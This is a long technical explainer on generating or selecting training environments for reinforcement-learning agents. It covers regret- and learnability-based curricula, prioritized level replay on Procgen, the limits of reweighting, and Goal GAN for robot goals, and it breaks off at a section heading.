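# Generating or Selecting Training Environments for Agents That Must Handle Varied Conditions

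## Two ways to supply varied training conditions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward, which is often zero. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step it takes to arrive. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return. Common algorithms also train a value estimate, which predicts the remaining return at each step, and use the difference between the prediction and the outcome to determine which actions to make more likely.

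Agents that learn this way tend to fail when their surroundings change even slightly, so developers vary the conditions during training. One family of methods generates new environments or goals as training goes on, often with an adversary that looks for the agent's weaknesses. The other chooses which existing environments the agent trains on, and how often. Many methods fall between the two.

### Levels, students and teachers

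In a simple example, an agent is trained in mazes on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one cell, the goal is in another, and each of the remaining 23 cells is either open or a wall. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal before time runs out, and no reward otherwise. A level is a fully specified training environment, including its layout, physics and goal, so each of these mazes is one level. The level space is the set of all levels that the simulator's adjustable parameters can describe. Here it contains 25 × 24 × 2²³ mazes, or about five billion, and in many of them walls cut the goal off from the start.

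The agent in training is the student, and the procedure that decides which levels it trains on is the teacher. A teacher can be a neural network that is itself trained, but *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that scoring, replay, sampling or search will also do. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem unsupervised environment design. Given a simulator with free parameters and a student, the task is to produce a distribution of levels that helps that particular student keep learning.

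Domain randomisation, the simplest teacher, draws levels from one fixed distribution throughout training, regardless of how the student performs. In the maze, it would place the start, goal and walls at random. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) describes it as a teacher that assigns every level the same worth, which makes it the natural baseline for more sophisticated methods. Randomly placed walls seldom form corridors, so the student sees many cluttered levels but few real mazes.

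### From a closed set to a learned generator

At one extreme is selection, where the teacher has a fixed set of tasks, say 200 saved mazes, and can only change how often the student plays each. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) uses this setting, where the goal is good average performance over the same set of tasks.

Filtering removes the restriction to a closed set of levels. The teacher draws new mazes at random, lets the student try them, scores the results and keeps the highest-scoring mazes in a level buffer for training. By default, the version in *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) draws 5,000 random levels, keeps the best 1,000, trains for 50 rounds on an equal mix of buffered and new random levels, and then rebuilds the buffer from a new draw. Because the teacher doesn't design levels, it relies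 on random draws to find useful ones, and each draw is less likely to do so as the level space grows.

Editing builds on levels the teacher has already found. ACCEL, the method of Parker-Holder and colleagues, can start from an empty room and add or remove a few blocks or move the goal. It then tests the student on the edited level and keeps the level if its score is high. Repeated many times, these small changes add up to elaborate mazes that random drawing would almost never produce. The method relies on the assumption that a small change to a level makes a small change to its score, which fails when a single added block seals off the goal.

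At the far end of the range, a learned generator is trained with a reward that depends on how the student performs. In PAIRED (Dennis et al.), the generator places the student, then the goal, then obstacles one at a time. In principle, it can learn what makes a maze hard for this student and build more mazes with those features. But training the generator adds a second reinforcement-learning problem, and an awkward one, because the reward arrives only after the student has played the finished maze, which makes it hard to tell which blocks contributed to the reward.

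The usual terms blur these distinctions, especially for filtering. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a teacher that curates random levels as working by "prioritized selection rather than active generation". *SPADE* (2026) defines unsupervised environment design as generating environments "instead of selecting from a fixed pool", but then lists the same kind of teacher under that heading. Some of the confusion comes from the algorithm both papers have in view, prioritized level replay (PLR), which was introduced in *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) and accepts either a finite list of levels or an endless stream. PLR is selection when it is given a list of, say, 200 levels, since the student never sees any others, and filtering when it is given a random generator, which supplies new levels until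 training stops.

If PLR with a random generator beats a learned generator, the result favors filtering, but it is no evidence that a fixed set of mazes would have been enough. Some papers distinguish filtering newly generated levels from selecting from a fixed set. Rutherford and colleagues contrast their effectively unbounded supply of levels with the limited pool used by Tzannetos and colleagues, and *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) separates selective sampling from algorithms that need every problem at the start.

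A method's name is a poor guide to where its levels come from, because the source of the levels and the way they are scored are separate choices. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026), a recent benchmark of walking robots, lists fourteen curricula by where new levels come from, whether a buffer replays them, whether the teacher edits them and how it scores them. On the division above, three are forms of domain randomisation, two filter, five edit and three use a learned generator. The remaining one, a standard robotics curriculum, moves the student up and down through graded versions of 256 terrains that stay the same for the whole run, which is in effect selection from a closed set. One of the five editing methods carries the name PAIRED because it uses PAIRED's score, although it drops PAIRED's generator.

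### Why the hardest levels are the wrong ones

An adversarial teacher that looks for levels where the student's return is lowest can produce levels that teach the student nothing. In the maze, it can guarantee the lowest possible return, 0, by walling off the goal. Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem with a simulated one-legged hopper whose joints the teacher could push. They capped the teacher's strength at first and raised the cap over 300 iterations. Once the teacher that minimised return reached full strength, the hopper's return went to zero and stayed there.

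Regret is the standard repair. It is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the student gets there:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\theta}(\pi') - V^{\theta}(\pi)$$

Here π is the student's policy, θ is the level and V is the expected return. On the sealed maze, the best achievable return and the student's return are both 0, so the regret is 0 and the teacher gains nothing by proposing it. A maze that the student already solves also has no regret, so the teacher gains only by proposing levels that another policy could solve better than the student does.

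The two rules can also favor different policies. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, policy A returns 0 on both of two levels, while policy B returns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Worst-case return favors A, because A's lowest return is 0 and B's is −1. Few designers would want A, and worst-case regret favors B, because A forgoes 100 on the first level while B forgoes only 1 on the second.

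When quicker solutions receive more reward, the teacher maximizes regret by proposing the easiest maze that the student cannot yet solve. With γ = 0.99, reaching a goal five steps away is worth about 0.95, and reaching one twenty steps away is worth about 0.82. If the student fails both mazes, its regret is higher on the shorter one. Using regret also provides a guarantee about the student's worst case if student and teacher reach an equilibrium.

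### Scoring a level

The difficulty is that computing regret requires the best achievable return, which for most levels nobody knows. PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and takes its best return on the level minus the student's average. Most other teachers make do with quantities that the student's own training already produces. The building block is the error in the value estimate V at step t, and a weighted sum of the errors from that step onward:

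$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k$$

In these formulas r is the reward, s the state, T the length of the episode, and λ a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much the later errors count. A positive A means that the episode went better than predicted from step t on. Three scores follow:

$$\text{absolute value loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} |A_t|$$

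$$\text{positive value loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max(A_t, 0)$$

$$\text{best return seen minus current return} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big)$$

The original version of PLR uses absolute value loss. The reasoning is that outcomes fluctuate on levels at the edge of the student's ability, so its predictions are inaccurate and the score is high, whereas on hopeless levels it correctly predicts failure and the score stays low. Positive value loss counts only outcomes that are better than predicted. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, consider this an odd proxy for regret, since a challenging level should go worse than expected. The third score, MaxMC (maximum Monte Carlo), compares the highest return the student has ever had on the level, R_max, with the return that the value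 estimate now predicts.

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) groups such estimates of regret in one family and scores based on success in another. The main success-based score is learnability, p(1−p), where p is the student's success rate on the level. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. Tzannetos and colleagues derived a slightly more general form, p(p\*−p), where p\* is the best achievable success rate; it becomes p(1−p) when the level is fully solvable. Their simplest case is a set of one-step tasks with two actions, only one of which can reach the goal. The student's policy changes only after a success, which happens with probability p, and the change is smaller the closer the policy already is to the best one. Multiplying p by the size of the change gives the expected improvement from one attempt. Learnability requires a clear definition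 of success and several attempts per level to estimate p.

If γ and λ are both 1 and the student cannot tell how an episode will end until the last step, an accurate value estimate stays at p throughout. A is then 1−p after a success and −p after a failure. Averaged over many episodes, positive value loss is p(1−p) and absolute value loss is 2p(1−p), while MaxMC is 1−p once the student has succeeded at least once. With accurate value estimates, the two value losses would therefore rank levels by learnability, and MaxMC would rank them by regret. Real value estimates are noisier, and Rutherford and colleagues suspect that this is why the scores misjudged levels in their experiments.

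The choice between regret and learnability would remain even with perfect estimates. Take three mazes, all solvable, where the best achievable return is 1 and regret is therefore 1−p:

| Maze | Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long winding corridor | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One wall to walk around | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Regret ranks the corridor first and the open room last. Learnability ranks the single wall first and the corridor last, below a room that the student has nearly mastered. Regret's ordering is reasonable because the student has the most to gain in the corridor. Learnability's is reasonable too, because the student gets no reward to learn from there as long as it never reaches the goal. Learnability measures how much the student is likely to learn from its next attempt, and it scores the corridor zero, the same as a sealed maze.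 The three value-based scores also give both mazes zero in the ideal case, because a record of only failures looks the same whether or not a solution exists.

Regret can also stay high when there is nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student, with the goal in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. The correct arm gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1. A student that guesses averages 0, so its regret is 1 on both mazes, and training cannot lower the larger of the two regrets. Ordinary mazes in the example give a reward of 0.9, so a teacher that maximises regret keeps choosing the T-mazes and stops offering the others. Selecting mazes by learnability does not avoid the problem, because a student that guesses succeeds half the time,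 which gives the T-mazes the maximum learnability score.

### Overfitting, distribution shift and held-out levels

Whichever score is used, the supply of levels can cause two problems. The first is overfitting to levels, where the student learns behaviour tied to particular training levels that fails on new ones from the same distribution. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a maze in which blue tiles lead to the goal and the student sees only the adjacent cells. One training level has a shortcut. A student that recognises this level from its opening view can take the shortcut from memory and ignore the tiles. In a new maze with the same opening view, it is likely to follow the memorised route.

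Distribution shift is a difference between the levels used in training and those that the agent is meant to handle. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner and then has to find cheese that is mostly elsewhere. A teacher can also cause distribution shift by filling training with levels that the simulator allows but the real task never contains.

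Held-out levels are ones the designer sets aside and never uses for training. Suppose a designer has 600 mazes typical of the intended task, trains on 500 and holds out 100. A student that solves 95% of the 500 and 60% of the 100 has overfitted. The generalisation gap is the average return on training levels minus the average return on held-out levels, and both Jiang and colleagues, in *Prioritized Level Replay*, and Garcin and colleagues use it as their measure. Suppose a second student trains on mazes from a generator and solves 90% of those, but only 55% of the designer's 500 mazes and 55% of the 100. The gap between the designer's two groups is zero, even though this student does worse than the first on both. To catch such cases, Garcin and colleagues add a second measure, the shift-induced gap, which is the average return on levels as the teacher serves them minus the average return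 when every original training level counts equally.

The held-out mazes reveal the second student's failure only because they come from the intended task. The student would have done well on new mazes from the generator. Selecting from a fixed set of levels is more likely to cause overfitting than distribution shift, because every level comes from the intended task but the number of levels is limited. It can still cause some shift, because a teacher that replays a few levels far more often than the rest changes the training distribution.

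## Procgen: replaying a fixed set of 200 game levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple video games. It is the clearest case of selection from a closed set. A program builds each level from a random seed, which determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies and objects appear. In the benchmark's easy setting, the student trains on 200 levels of one game for 25 million steps and then plays levels it has never seen.

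### How prioritized level replay picks a level

For each level the student has played, PLR stores a score and the number of the last episode played on that level.

1. The teacher chooses between a new level and a repeat. In a closed set, the chance of a repeat equals the share of levels the student has already seen, so it is 25% after 50 levels and 100% after all 200.
2. For a new level, the teacher picks one of the unseen levels at random. For a repeat, it draws from the replay distribution below.
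3. The student plays the level, and the episode joins the data for its next update.
4. The teacher overwrites the level's score with the absolute value loss from that episode and notes the episode number.

The replay distribution has two parts, one for scores and one for staleness:

$$P_{\text{replay}}(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

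Rank is a level's place when the teacher sorts all seen levels by score, highest first, and the temperature β controls how strongly the teacher favours the top of that list. c is the number of episodes so far, C is the episode in which the student last played the level, and ρ is the share of repeats chosen by staleness.

Jiang and colleagues used β = 0.1 on Procgen, which makes the exponent 10. The second-ranked level then gets 1/1024 of the weight of the first, and the score part picks the top level about 99.9% of the time. Once the student predicts its own results on that level more accurately, the level's score drops and another level takes first place.

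The teacher takes staleness into account because a level's score becomes outdated as the student changes, and replaying the level is the only way to update it. With ρ = 0.1, the teacher chooses one repeat in ten by staleness. For those repeats, a level last played 400 episodes ago is twice as likely to be chosen as one last played 200 episodes ago. The gains on Procgen appeared only when the teacher used both scores and staleness.

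### The original results

In the 2021 experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents per game with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tested them on 100 unseen levels. Averaged over the 16 games, the test return with replay was 128% of that with uniform sampling, with statistically significant gains in 10 games. The effect varied widely between games. In BigFish, replay raised the test return from 3.7 to 10.9, while in Maze the return was 5.5 under both methods.

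The strongest competing method at the time, UCB-DrAC, altered the images the student saw but not the choice of levels, and reached 130%. Together the two methods reached 176%, a larger gain than their separate gains combined, which suggests that they address different weaknesses. The choice of score also mattered, as a teacher that favoured levels where the student's returns had recently changed fastest reached only 103%.

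Training on a fixed set of levels can work better than training on an unlimited supply if the teacher chooses well. On a family of gridworld puzzles with about four billion possible levels, a student that replayed 6,000 of them did better on new levels than one that drew uniformly from all four billion. Jiang and colleagues ran this comparison only three times. The original form of PLR also has no guarantee about the student's worst-case performance. Jiang and colleagues set out to provide one in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*.

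### Why students memorise levels

Uniform sampling leaves a large gap in performance between old and new levels because the student is rewarded for memorising. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) compared this behaviour to speed-running, where a player who knows a level by heart takes a running jump without waiting to see where it lands. They modelled a training level as always responding the same way to the same sequence of actions. They proved that a policy that identifies its level can do at least as well on the training set as one that tracks only the state of the game, and possibly better. Maximising training return therefore encourages the student to recognise levels.

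Their experiments used CoinRun, a platform game with a coin worth 10 at the end of each level. An agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels averaged 9.14 and 9.05. This second agent was more cautious, taking on average almost five frames longer to reach the coin on training levels, in a game where an episode lasts about 45 to 50 frames.

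Bertran and colleagues also derived a bound on the generalisation gap, which Garcin and colleagues made the centre of their explanation of replay. In symbols, the gap is:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} V_i^{\pi} - \frac{1}{|L_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{i \in L_{\text{test}}} V_i^{\pi}$$

The bound is:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|} \times I(L;\pi)}$$

L is the set of training levels, |L| is the number of levels in it, and L_test is the set of held-out levels. As before, π is the policy and V is its expected return on a level. Every expected return lies between -D/2 and D/2. I(L;π) is the mutual information between the levels and the policy, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is high when the student behaves like a collection of separate policies, one per level.

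Suppose I = 4 and returns lie between −1 and 1, so D = 2. With 200 levels the bound is √(8/200 × 4) = 0.4. With 800 levels and the same I it is √(8/800 × 4) = 0.2, so quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound. A teacher with only 200 levels would have to cut I from 4 to 1 to get the same improvement. Selection can lower the bound only by reducing I, while generation can also increase |L|.

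The formula gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to. Bertran and colleagues bounded the gap averaged over random draws of the level set, and their I measures how much the learned policy depends on the set as a whole. Garcin and colleagues state the result for any given set and use a narrower quantity, how much the student's behaviour reveals about which level it is playing. The theorem does not directly cover that quantity, so the support for their account comes mostly from their measurements.

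### Can a classifier tell which level the student is playing?

In the Procgen agents, the policy and the value estimate share most of a neural network. Garcin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the current level from the output of the last shared layer, which is the student's internal representation of what it sees. Training the classifier did not change the student's network. With 200 levels, random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

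They compared uniform sampling with value-loss replay and with a teacher that used the classifier directly, favouring levels that were hard for the classifier to identify. The table gives averages over 16 games and five runs. Scores are percentages of the test score under uniform sampling, and the gap is the difference between the two scores.

| Teacher | Classifier accuracy | Training score | Test score | Gap |
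|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 49% | 153 | 100 | 53 |
| Value-loss replay | 35% | 170 | 130 | 40 |
| Avoiding identifiable levels | 19% | 113 | 97 | 16 |

Accuracy and the gap both decrease from the top of the table to the bottom. Across all games and teachers, the estimated mutual information had a correlation of 0.6 with the gap.

Avoiding identifiable levels produced by far the smallest gap and the lowest test score. The bound limits the difference between training and test returns but doesn't guarantee that either is high. A student that acts at random, for example, has no gap. This teacher kept the student away from levels it could recognise, even when it still had something to learn there, and the training score fell by 40 points. In Dodgeball it fell from 4.6 to 1.0, which left almost nothing to transfer to new levels. On the test levels the difference from uniform sampling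 is within the variation between runs, so the method reduced the gap without producing a useful gain.

Value-loss replay affects the classifier's accuracy even though it does not use the classifier. Suppose two levels open with the same view, and the student earns 10 in one and 4 in the other. The best general prediction from that view is 7, which is off by 3 both times. The value estimate can reach zero error only if the network detects some detail that identifies the level. When it does, the value loss on that level decreases, the level falls in the ranking, and the student stops collecting data there. Garcin and colleagues describe this as a form of rejection sampling that adjusts as the student learns.

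This mechanism is plausible but cannot fully explain the results. Value loss is also low on levels the student has mastered without memorizing them and on levels where it always fails. Across games and teachers, the correlation between value loss and mutual information was only −0.18. Replay raised the estimated mutual information in 5 of the 16 games, including Leaper, yet it also raised Leaper's test score from 4.5 to 7.1. The training score there rose by about as much, from 4.4 to 7.2, so the student had simply learned the game better.

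The averages show a similar split. Replay raised the test score by 30 points, with 17 from a higher training score and 13 from a smaller gap between training and test scores, so faster learning contributed at least as much as reduced memorisation. In an earlier version of the work, *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) named regularisation as the main cause of the improvement. That fits the percentage changes better than the point changes, since the test score rose by 30% and the training score by only 11%.

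Replay reduces memorisation more in some games than in others. In BigFish, many levels look alike, but a few have distinctive backgrounds that reveal when and where fish will appear. Replay cut the classifier's accuracy in this game from 67% to 17%. In Maze, the student sees the entire layout at every step and no two layouts match. Accuracy stayed above 60% under every teacher, and test scores barely moved. Altering the images looks more promising in such a game, since adding UCB-DrAC to replay raised the test return in Maze from 5.5 to 7.2 in the original experiments.

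### Miner, where more levels did not help

In 3 of the 16 games, replay did no better than uniform sampling on test levels and did worse on training levels. Based on the per-game scores, these games were FruitBot, Miner and StarPilot. Garcin and colleagues studied Miner further by running both methods with larger sets of training levels.

Under uniform sampling, the generalisation gap shrank as the set grew because test scores rose. Under replay, the gap also shrank, but because scores on the training set fell, and test scores did not keep improving. The replay-trained student had become good at a different mixture of levels from the one the designer supplied. When tested on levels in the proportions replay used, it scored about as well as the uniformly trained student did on the full set.

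The generalisation gap cannot detect this, because it falls whether test scores rise or training scores drop. The shift-induced gap is meant for such cases:

$$\text{ShiftGap}(\pi) = \sum_{i} P_{\Lambda}(i)\,V_i^{\pi} - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} V_i^{\pi}$$

P_Λ(i) is the probability that the teacher serves level i. Suppose a student averages 10 on 150 of its levels and 4 on the other 50, and the teacher draws 90% of episodes from the first group. The average over the served episodes is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. With equal weight on every level, the average is 8.5, so the shift gap is 9.4 − 8.5 = 0.9. If the student averages 7.5 on held-out levels, the generalisation gap is 8.5 − 7.5 = 1.0.

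In Miner, the shift gap matched, within measurement error, the amount by which replay trailed uniform sampling on the training set. Measuring the gap requires no held-out levels, but returns must be comparable across levels. The gap can be small even when the distribution has shifted, because a teacher that concentrates on levels where the student does badly lowers the gap's first term.

### What reweighting cannot add

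A teacher that selects from a fixed set of levels can change how often the student trains on each one, but it cannot add new levels. If none of the 200 levels contains a moving platform over a pit, the student cannot practise on one under any replay schedule. It may still cope with one at test time, since it often does well on Procgen's test levels, which are all new to it, but that depends on what the missing level has in common with the training levels. Garcin and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the number of training levels ultimately limits adaptive sampling, and they added a generator to address this.

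Reweighting has the same limit in supervised learning, where researchers have studied it in more detail. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by a weight, usually the example's probability in the target data divided by its probability in the training data. The method assumes that everything in the target data could also have appeared in training. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) point out that even methods that train on the worst case near the training data are only reweighting the same examples when the sample is finite.

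A second limit is that the weights on training examples may make no difference in the end if the network is large enough to fit all its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early on, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from an unweighted one. A penalty on large network weights restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, unlike down-weighting them.

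Zhai and colleagues explain why with a linear model that has more parameters than training examples. Each training step adds some multiple of each example's input to the model's parameters. Reweighting the examples changes those multiples, but the parameters can still move only in directions that the inputs span. Exactly one model reachable this way fits every example, so any weighting that drives the training error to zero ends at that model. The proof extends to very wide neural networks and to example weights that change during training, as long as each weight converges to a value above zero. Penalizing the size of the parameters helps only if the penalty is strong enough to stop the model from fitting its training data.

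Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) had already seen this in practice in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their method, group DRO, keeps shifting weight to whichever group of examples has the highest loss. They tested it on recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. Ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, because both had fitted the training examples in every group almost perfectly, leaving almost no loss to correct. With a strong penalty on network weights, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. With early stopping, the figures were 88.3% and 25.0%. On photographs of birds, group DRO reached 76.9% on the worst group even with standard settings, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training.

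In the main reply, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Wang, Chatterji and colleagues blamed the loss function. Under cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the penalty on a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as the model grows more confident. In the linear case, training then settles on the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, which does not move that boundary. Wang and colleagues replaced the exponential tail with one that shrinks more slowly, as a power of the confidence, so the weights still had an effect. Their loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy. In their theoretical setting, the weights that worked were the cubes of the standard ones, so a class ten times rarer needed a weight of about 1,000.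 This does not contradict the theorem of Zhai and colleagues, who themselves suggested new loss functions as a possible solution.

Later work has focused on the period before the effect of weighting fades. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, a 2021 analysis, found that when a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, the weights affect how quickly training converges. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common classes by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had improved on all four by about step 70. Their simplified model reaches the same endpoint with or without weights. *STaR-DRO* (2026), a method for group-robust fine-tuning,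 treats the penalty on the network's parameters as part of the robustness mechanism. It also waits until at least the second pass through the data before reweighting, because early losses are a poor guide to which groups are hard.

Unlike reweighting an image, replaying a level produces new data, because the student plays new episodes with its current policy. Procgen training also stops at 25 million steps, which for some games is long before the student has fitted all its levels. In Leaper, the uniformly trained student's training score was 4.4, against 7.2 with replay, so it still had much to learn. The supervised results suggest that some of replay's lead would fade if both students trained on the same 200 levels until they had mastered them, but the Procgen experiments stop too early to tell.

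## Robot goals: proposing new goals or choosing among known ones

In Procgen, the teacher could only choose from the designer's 200 levels. When a simulated robot must learn to reach any point in a room, the teacher can set any coordinates as the goal. The room stays the same, each goal defines one level, and the policy receives the goal as part of its observation. Early in training, though, most goals are useless because the robot usually gets a reward only when it arrives, so it learns nothing from a goal it never reaches. Some goals are impossible to reach because they lie inside walls.

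The choice of goals matters most when rewards are this rare. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) analyses a simple task in which an agent must intercept a target. Starting with easier versions of the task helped only marginally when informative rewards were frequent, but when rewards were rare, the agent sometimes could not learn without the easier versions. The main robot experiments on the choice of goals date from 2017 to 2021 and are no longer the state of the art, but they compare several sources of goals on the same tasks.

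### Goal GAN

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a learned generator. Their Goal GAN adapts the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which a generator turns random noise into samples and a discriminator learns to tell those samples from real examples. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator proposes 200 goals, and the teacher adds 100 from a store of earlier ones so that the student does not forget them.
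2. The student trains on all 300, earning a reward of 1 for coming close enough to the goal.
3. The teacher labels a goal as intermediate if the student's success rate on it was between 0.1 and 0.9.
4. Both networks train on the labelled goals, which moves the generator's next proposals towards the intermediate ones.

For most goals, the success rate is measured over at most four attempts, so "intermediate" means at least one success and at least one failure. The teacher therefore looks for any goal whose measured learnability, as defined earlier, is above zero.

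An ordinary discriminator sees only good examples and generated ones. Florensa and colleagues added bad examples, because good ones are scarce early on. With y = 1 for an intermediate goal and y = 0 for any other, the discriminator D and generator G minimise:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_g\big[y_g(D(g)-1)^2 + (1-y_g)(D(g)+1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[(D(G(z))+1)^2\big]$$

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_z\big[D(G(z))^2\big]$$

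Here g is a goal from the previous round and z is the noise. The discriminator learns to output 1 for intermediate goals and −1 for both rejected and generated ones. The generator learns to produce goals for which the discriminator outputs 0.

A generator with random initial settings would mostly propose goals that the student cannot reach. Florensa and colleagues therefore first ran the untrained student and trained the generator to propose goals similar to the places the student visited. They then added random noise to each proposal, which spread the goals outwards.

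The main test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", with eight joints. Its goals were positions on the floor, either in an open square or in a U-shaped maze. In both, the ant learned faster with Goal GAN than with uniform sampling. Rewarding the ant for getting closer to the goal did not help, because the ant learned to stand still to avoid further penalties. Only about 20% of the generated goals were of intermediate difficulty, but this share held steady as the ant improved.

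Florensa and colleagues also tested a filtering teacher, which drew goals uniformly from the reachable area and kept only those of intermediate difficulty. It did slightly better than Goal GAN but needed orders of magnitude more attempts to label its candidates. It was also told in advance which goals were reachable, information that might not be available in practice.

### How the number of dimensions affects random drawing

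Drawing goals at random becomes less practical as the reachable share of the goal space shrinks. To test this, Florensa and colleagues replaced the ant with a point that can accelerate in any direction in N dimensions. Goals could lie anywhere between −5 and 5 in each dimension, but the point could move only between −1 and 1 in the second dimension and between −0.3 and 0.3 in each one after that. The reachable region is 20% of the space in two dimensions, and each further dimension multiplies that share by 0.06.

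As N rose, uniform sampling covered fewer of the reachable goals, while Goal GAN's coverage fell much less. A generator trained on every attempted goal, regardless of difficulty, also got worse. The best policy is to move in a straight line, so a reward for getting closer to the goal gave perfect results. The task was hard only because the student rarely received a goal it could reach.

A simpler example shows how quickly random drawing breaks down. Suppose a goal has k independent parameters and is useful only if each one falls in the right half of its range. A random draw is then useful with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The number of draws K needed for a 95% chance of at least one useful goal is:

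$$K \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-2^{-k})}$$

The table applies this to 5,000 draws, the number that the filtering teacher of Rutherford and colleagues makes at a time.

| k | Share of useful goals | Expected useful goals in 5,000 draws | Draws for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 625 | 23 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | about 20 | 766 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | about 1 | about 12,300 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 0.000005 | about 3.2 billion |

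At k = 8, a filter finds about 20 useful goals in 5,000 draws, although a buffer of 1,000 would consist mostly of other goals. At k = 30, the chance of drawing even one useful goal in 5,000 draws is about 1 in 215,000, so there would almost certainly be none for any scoring rule to select.

Building on known goals avoids this problem. If a teacher takes a useful goal and redraws one parameter, the new goal is useful half the time, whether k is 8 or 30. The teacher only needs a useful goal to start from, which Goal GAN gets from the places the untrained student visits.

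### Why counting parameters misleads

In this example k counts only the parameters that matter. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the same calculation for the settings of a learning algorithm. If three settings matter, 23 random trials give a 95% chance of a good combination, regardless of how many irrelevant settings also vary. A simulator with 30 parameters, 27 of which change only colours and textures that the student ignores, therefore has an effective dimension of 3 and belongs in the first row of the table. Random drawing benefits from the lower effective dimension even if nobody knows which three parameters matter.

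Effective dimension also covers combinations of parameters. *Multiform Evolution for High-Dimensional Problems with Low Effective Dimensionality* (2024) defines a function as having effective dimension d if it changes only along d directions in the parameter space, which span a linear subspace, and stays constant along all directions perpendicular to them. Suppose a robot pushes a box along a rail, and difficulty depends only on the distance and direction from start to goal. The start and goal positions are two parameters, but only their difference matters, so the effective dimension is 1. Regret in mazes may also depend on only a few features of the layout.

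A list of parameters doesn't show how many of them matter, so the effective dimension has to be measured. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured it for the settings of reinforcement-learning algorithms. For some variants, tuning three settings gave most of the available improvement, while for others performance kept rising almost in proportion to the number of settings tuned.

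A low parameter count can also be misleading, because a parameter's useful range may be much narrower than half. Florensa and colleagues put the feasible share of the six-dimensional point-mass space at 0.00023, close to the row for k = 12. The intervals they state give a smaller share, 0.2 × 0.06⁴, or about 2.6 in a million. The published figure roughly fits if it also counts goals just outside the feasible region that the point can get close enough to for a reward. With either figure, six narrow parameters are at least as restrictive as twelve that each allow half the range.

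### Choosing goals by disagreement

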